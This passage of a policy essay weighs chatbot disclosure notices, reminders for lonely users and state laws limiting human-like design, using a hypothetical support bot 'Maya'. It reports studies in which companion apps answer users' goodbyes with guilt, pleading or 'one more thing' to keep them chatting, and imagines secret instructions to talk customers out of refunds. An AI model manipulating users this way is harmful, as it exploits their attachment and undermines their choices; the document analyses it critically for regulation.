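The effect of showing people the instructions may be the more useful finding for regulators. The three US nonprofits that opposed the FTC's accuracy proposal had suggested that companies publish their system prompts, and this experiment gives some reason to think this would change how people react, at least if the text appears right before the chat. If Maya had secret instructions to talk customers out of refunds, a notice that Maya is an AI would do little to protect them compared with seeing the instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that disclosing the instructions depends on what the company chooses to report, so they want the disclosure to be binding and open to audit.

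Knowing more about AI in general may not make people more cautious about relying on chatbots either. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people used an AI assistant that argued against expert recommendations. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, though they did not trust it more. This is weak evidence about disclosure, because the experiment did not test a disclosure notice and people may misjudge their own AI literacy.

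### Reminders for lonely users

People who use companion chatbots usually know they are talking to a machine, but *Beyond humanism* describes how they can still feel that they are talking to "someone". In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, one participant had talked to a chatbot about the pain of possibly losing her boyfriend. "I feel sad that I'm talking to an AI," she said, because she felt she had nobody else to turn to. A reminder would not have corrected a false belief, since she already knew she was talking to an AI and was sad about it.

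Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, object to mandatory reminders partly for this reason. They made their case in a February 2026 opinion paper, which the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee summarized in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They think reminders are unlikely to reduce the risks much for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to. They also fear that reminders could make isolated people more distressed.

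The danger of a reminder probably depends on the conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. A reminder may do little harm in a casual chat, but more when someone has turned to the chatbot out of loneliness. Campos-Castillo also mentioned a young person who died by suicide, whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. That death is a reason for great care, although the message alone doesn't show that a reminder contributed to it.

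WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station, reported the argument as a challenge to reminder rules in New York and California. The argument applies equally to the Commission's guidelines, which recommend reminders for people in distress and for people who may become attached to a companion. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr supports the first half of the argument, since telling people what they already knew changed almost nothing. There is much less evidence that reminders cause harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves urge researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026).

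Until someone does that research, a cautious provider could put the reminder at the start of each session. This would at least avoid interrupting a user who is describing a breakup.

### Notice as a protection for choice

Supporters of disclosure can reply that it is worthwhile even if it doesn't change anyone's feelings. The California legislator who wrote AB 410 defended the bill by saying that people have a right to know "who—or what" they are interacting with. On this view, the law should respect the choice of a user who knows that Maya is software and stays fond of it, but a user who thinks Maya is a woman at a keyboard hasn't had the chance to make that choice.

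The sales-call experiment supports this argument more than the one about calibrated trust. Far fewer customers bought anything once they knew the caller was a machine, so the information mattered to their decision and was material in the FTC's terms, whether or not their dislike of the bot was fair.

The right to choose is a much stronger reason for the first notice than for later reminders. Someone who has talked to a companion every day for a year already knows it is a machine, so another reminder gives them no new information. The argument also assumes that the user can choose freely, which is harder to believe of a lonely thirteen-year-old who stays up every night talking to a chatbot.

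## The case for limiting human-like design: "Mirages" and the companion chatbot laws

Supporters of design limits want to change the features that a notice leaves in place, such as a chatbot's name, voice and declarations of affection.

### The argument of "Mirages"

In "Mirages", Abercrombie and colleagues argue that human-likeness is a matter of degree. Every chatbot is somewhat human-like because it converses, uses language and does a job that people otherwise do. Beyond that, no single feature determines how human it seems. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Roger Scruton, in which a painter puts down lines and patches of color and at some point viewers see a face. Similarly, a first name makes a chatbot seem a little more human, and a list of supposed preferences adds to the effect.

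"Mirages" sorts human-like cues into four groups. Voice includes tone, accent and hesitations such as "um". Content includes opinions, professed empathy, the word "I" and claims to do things that require a body. Style includes pleasantries and expressions of confidence or doubt. Role is the position people give the system, such as secretary or medical adviser.

According to "Mirages", trust in a system grows with human-like cues "whether or not the trust is warranted". A warm voice may make a patient more likely to act on a diagnosis without making the diagnosis more accurate. Abercrombie and colleagues therefore want designers to leave out gratuitous cues, though they don't object to all human-like cues. They worry much less about someone who shouts at a robot vacuum cleaner than about someone who confides in a chatbot marketed as empathetic.

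Some cues that make a chatbot sound like a person can also protect users. The phrase "I'm not sure, but", for example, can stop a user from relying on an answer that may be wrong. A rule that simply minimized human-likeness would remove that warning.

An example at the start of the paper shows how small the changes can be. A user asks a chatbot, "Don't you love the feeling of sun on your skin?" In the original reply, the chatbot denies having a body or emotions, but it calls itself "I" and adds, "I understand that many people enjoy" the sensation. In the rewritten reply, "generative language models" have no body, and "the data used to develop this model" suggests that many people enjoy the sun. Both replies give the user much the same information, but the rewrite removes the apparent speaker and the claim to understand.

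"Mirages" is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments. Its recommendations are for designers and researchers, not legislators, although it cites California's bot law and one of Atleson's FTC posts. Claypool made a similar argument to governments the same year. He wanted authorities to enforce existing laws and legislators to write new ones, because users tend to like and trust chatbots more when they are more human-like, which gives companies a commercial reason to design them that way. He also cited a Reuters report that the companion app Replika received messages almost daily from users who believed their chatbots were sentient.

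### Newer evidence on cues

Companies can adjust many of these cues. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, listed 14 human-like behaviors and measured how often four leading models from 2024 showed them. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each model, and three other models labeled most of the behaviors. All four models used first-person pronouns in more than half of their messages, and validated the user just as often. Human-like behavior was most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

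For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. An inspector who read only a chatbot's first reply would therefore miss much of this behavior.

The researchers then had 1,101 people talk to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. About half talked to a version told to behave in human-like ways often, and the rest to a version told to do so rarely. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This supports Claypool's view that companies could reduce the cues. But even the second version scored above the middle of the scale, and "Mirages" accepts that people will personify chatbots whatever designers do. The experiment also measured only how human the chatbot seemed, so it can't show that fewer cues would prevent harm.

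Research on companion apps comes closer to measuring harm. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in short chats, each ending with a farewell. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these farewells used tactics such as guilt, pressure or a refusal to let the user go. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics in 200 farewells, so manipulation is avoidable in companion apps.

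They then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who knew they were chatting with an AI. After 15 minutes each participant sent a goodbye and received one of six replies:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?", with a complaint that they had only just met | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
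| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain the effect, but enjoyment did not. Politeness seems to have mattered too. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In 43%, the person replied courteously; one participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

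A notice would not have helped these participants, although an extra minute is a small loss and the experiment covered only one session with an unfamiliar chatbot. Companies may also have their own reason to stop, because in another experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others.

### How the laws reach design

China published draft rules on anthropomorphic AI services in December 2025. In the United States, the states have acted first. By September 2026, 12 of them had passed laws on companion chatbots, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted. (Atleson, who wrote the FTC's posts, had by then moved to a law firm.)

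All 12 laws require disclosure and a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add stricter duties when the user is a minor, generally including "reasonable measures" against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Colorado also restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals such as dietitians and attorneys. California's law lacks the stronger bans on manipulative techniques found in Washington and Oregon, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

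Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets individuals sue, as the title of Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* indicates. The law, Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, adult or child. With minors, operators must also act against "manipulative engagement techniques", including excessive praise designed to foster attachment, mimicry of a romantic partnership, and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave.

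The last of these describes "Please don't leave, I need you!" almost exactly. The promise of "one more thing" held people more than twice as long, but it is harder to fit because it simulates no distress. A separate item on statements that discourage breaks might cover it. None of these protections would have applied to the participants in the goodbye experiment, whose average age was 42.

New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, too late for the count of 12. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists a dozen features that operators may not provide to anyone under 18. Some of them, such as encouraging self-harm, have few defenders. Others are ordinary human-like cues of the kind that "Mirages" catalogued. The chatbot may not:

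- suggest that it is human, is alive or experiences human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present opinions as its own, even if the user asks for them
- flatter the user
- bring up personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session

The law covers any generative AI system that converses and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to general assistants as well as companion chatbots. From January 1, 2027, the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

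California passed another law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). An auditor could use simulated conversations like those of Ibrahim and colleagues to look for cues that appear only after a few turns.

### Maya under New York's law

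New York exempts chatbots that companies offer solely for customer service, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Whether Maya is exempt therefore depends on how it responds when a customer starts talking about a breakup. The exemption applies if Maya will discuss only the product, but probably not if it offers sympathy and advice.

In that case "I missed you" would very likely break the law if the user is a minor, because it suggests a human emotion. The attorney general would not have to show that the sentence misled anyone or affected a purchase, so the case would be much easier to prove than one under Section 5. If Maya then asked about a sick parent the user had mentioned the week before, that question would also break the 12-hour rule.

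It is less clear whether the ban on seeming human covers the photograph, because the ban applies to outputs that the chatbot generates and an employee chose the picture. The state might have a stronger case under another clause, which forbids features that deceive minors about a companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The slogan "truly understands you" is advertising, not a feature of the chatbot, so addressing it would still require the false-claims approach.

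The seller could let the chatbot keep saying "I missed you" to adults if it first checked the age of everyone who might see it, but for a support chatbot, dropping the sentence would surely be cheaper.

### What the limits could cost

Human-like design may help some of the people these laws protect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity. Average loneliness scores fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among 54 people who talked to a chatbot they knew was an AI, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among 46 who talked to another person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when those participants were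 included.

Another experiment in the same paper suggested that the chatbot helped especially by making people feel heard. This complicates the argument in "Mirages", because professed empathy is one of the cues it criticizes. A companion that replied only in the style of the rewritten sunshine answer might lose much of its benefit.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), calls the reductions "momentary". *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months. It found that lonely people may turn to chatbots for company and that doing so may make them lonelier over time (reported in Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Because the study followed people's own choices, it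 is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. The two findings are compatible, since a chat can cheer someone up in the evening and still make them less likely to call a friend the following week.

IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the companion bills as seeking to "regulate loneliness". Most of the states have narrowed that aim by reserving their strictest rules for minors. But a tech industry group warned that New York's law might cut teenagers off from tutoring tools, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

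The law's vagueness makes that more likely. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final text drops this condition and doesn't define flattery, so an AI tutor that tells a student "That's a smart question" might be breaking the law. Washington's wording is better because it covers only "excessive" praise designed to create attachment or prolong use, which leaves room for ordinary encouragement. However, the state then has to prove what the praise was designed to do.

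New York's rule on opinions is also open to a First Amendment challenge. The three nonprofits that opposed the FTC's accuracy proposal said that the government may not regulate the substance of AI output, which New York's rule does explicitly. The state could reply that it is protecting children from a product's design. That argument seems stronger for a chatbot that pleads with a child to stay than for one that gives an opinion on a poem. If a court struck down one clause, the law's own terms would keep the rest in force.

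The restrictions will also affect adults, because an operator may offer the restricted features only to people whose age it has checked, and it can't accept a user's word that they are an adult. It must offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and it must delete the data immediately after the check. Even so, an adult who wants a companion to remember last week's conversation will have to prove their age first. Some will find that embarrassing, particularly if the companion is romantic.

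### Does the case depend on whether models understand?

"Mirages" assumes that dialogue systems have no thoughts and can't feel empathy, and Claypool agrees. Suppose they are wrong, and Maya really misses its users.

The argument about misplaced trust would hold even if chatbots had real feelings, because it depends on how much people trust a chatbot compared with how reliable it is. A chatbot that felt real sympathy could still give bad advice about a rash. This argument instead weakens as chatbots become more accurate, because people's trust in them becomes better deserved.

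The argument about exploited attachment would also hold if a chatbot really had feelings. A salesman who was really lonely would still be wrong to beg customers not to leave his shop. In the goodbye experiment, the message that kept people longest contained no claim to have feelings.

The accusation of lying would be harder to support. De Freitas and colleagues note in their loneliness paper that Replika has advertised that it "genuinely cares about you". A regulator could no longer safely call that claim false, though it could still ask the company to substantiate it.

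Only some clauses of New York's law depend on whether chatbots have feelings. The ban on suggesting that a chatbot experiences human emotions applies whether or not the suggestion is true. The ban on deceiving minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature" depends on chatbots not being sentient, which an operator could dispute in court. Washington's ban on "simulating" distress has a milder version of this problem, because the word implies that the distress isn't real. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by banning expressions of distress whether or not the distress is real.

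Ohio's House Bill 469 would take the opposite course and declare AI systems non-sentient by law. The declaration might keep the dispute over sentience out of an Ohio courtroom, but a legislature has no special knowledge of whether it is true, and the rules against manipulative goodbyes don't depend on it.

Similar caution applies to chatbots that deny having feelings. The rewritten reply in "Mirages" states that language models have no physical form, which is safe enough, and that they have no emotions, which is a much bigger claim. Replacing "I" with "language models" makes the denial sound more authoritative without adding evidence. Claypool wrote in 2023 that the scientific consensus was clearly against chatbots having human-like minds, and he may well be right. But if a seller needs evidence to advertise that Maya cares, it should also need evidence to program Maya to say it feels nothing.

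The FTC would be unlikely to pursue such a denial, since it is hard to see what a customer would lose by believing it. A seller can still write a more careful script. If a user asks whether Maya really missed them, Maya could reply that it is a computer program, that it generates such sentences automatically, and that they are not good evidence of feelings. The seller could defend that reply without proving anything about machine consciousness.
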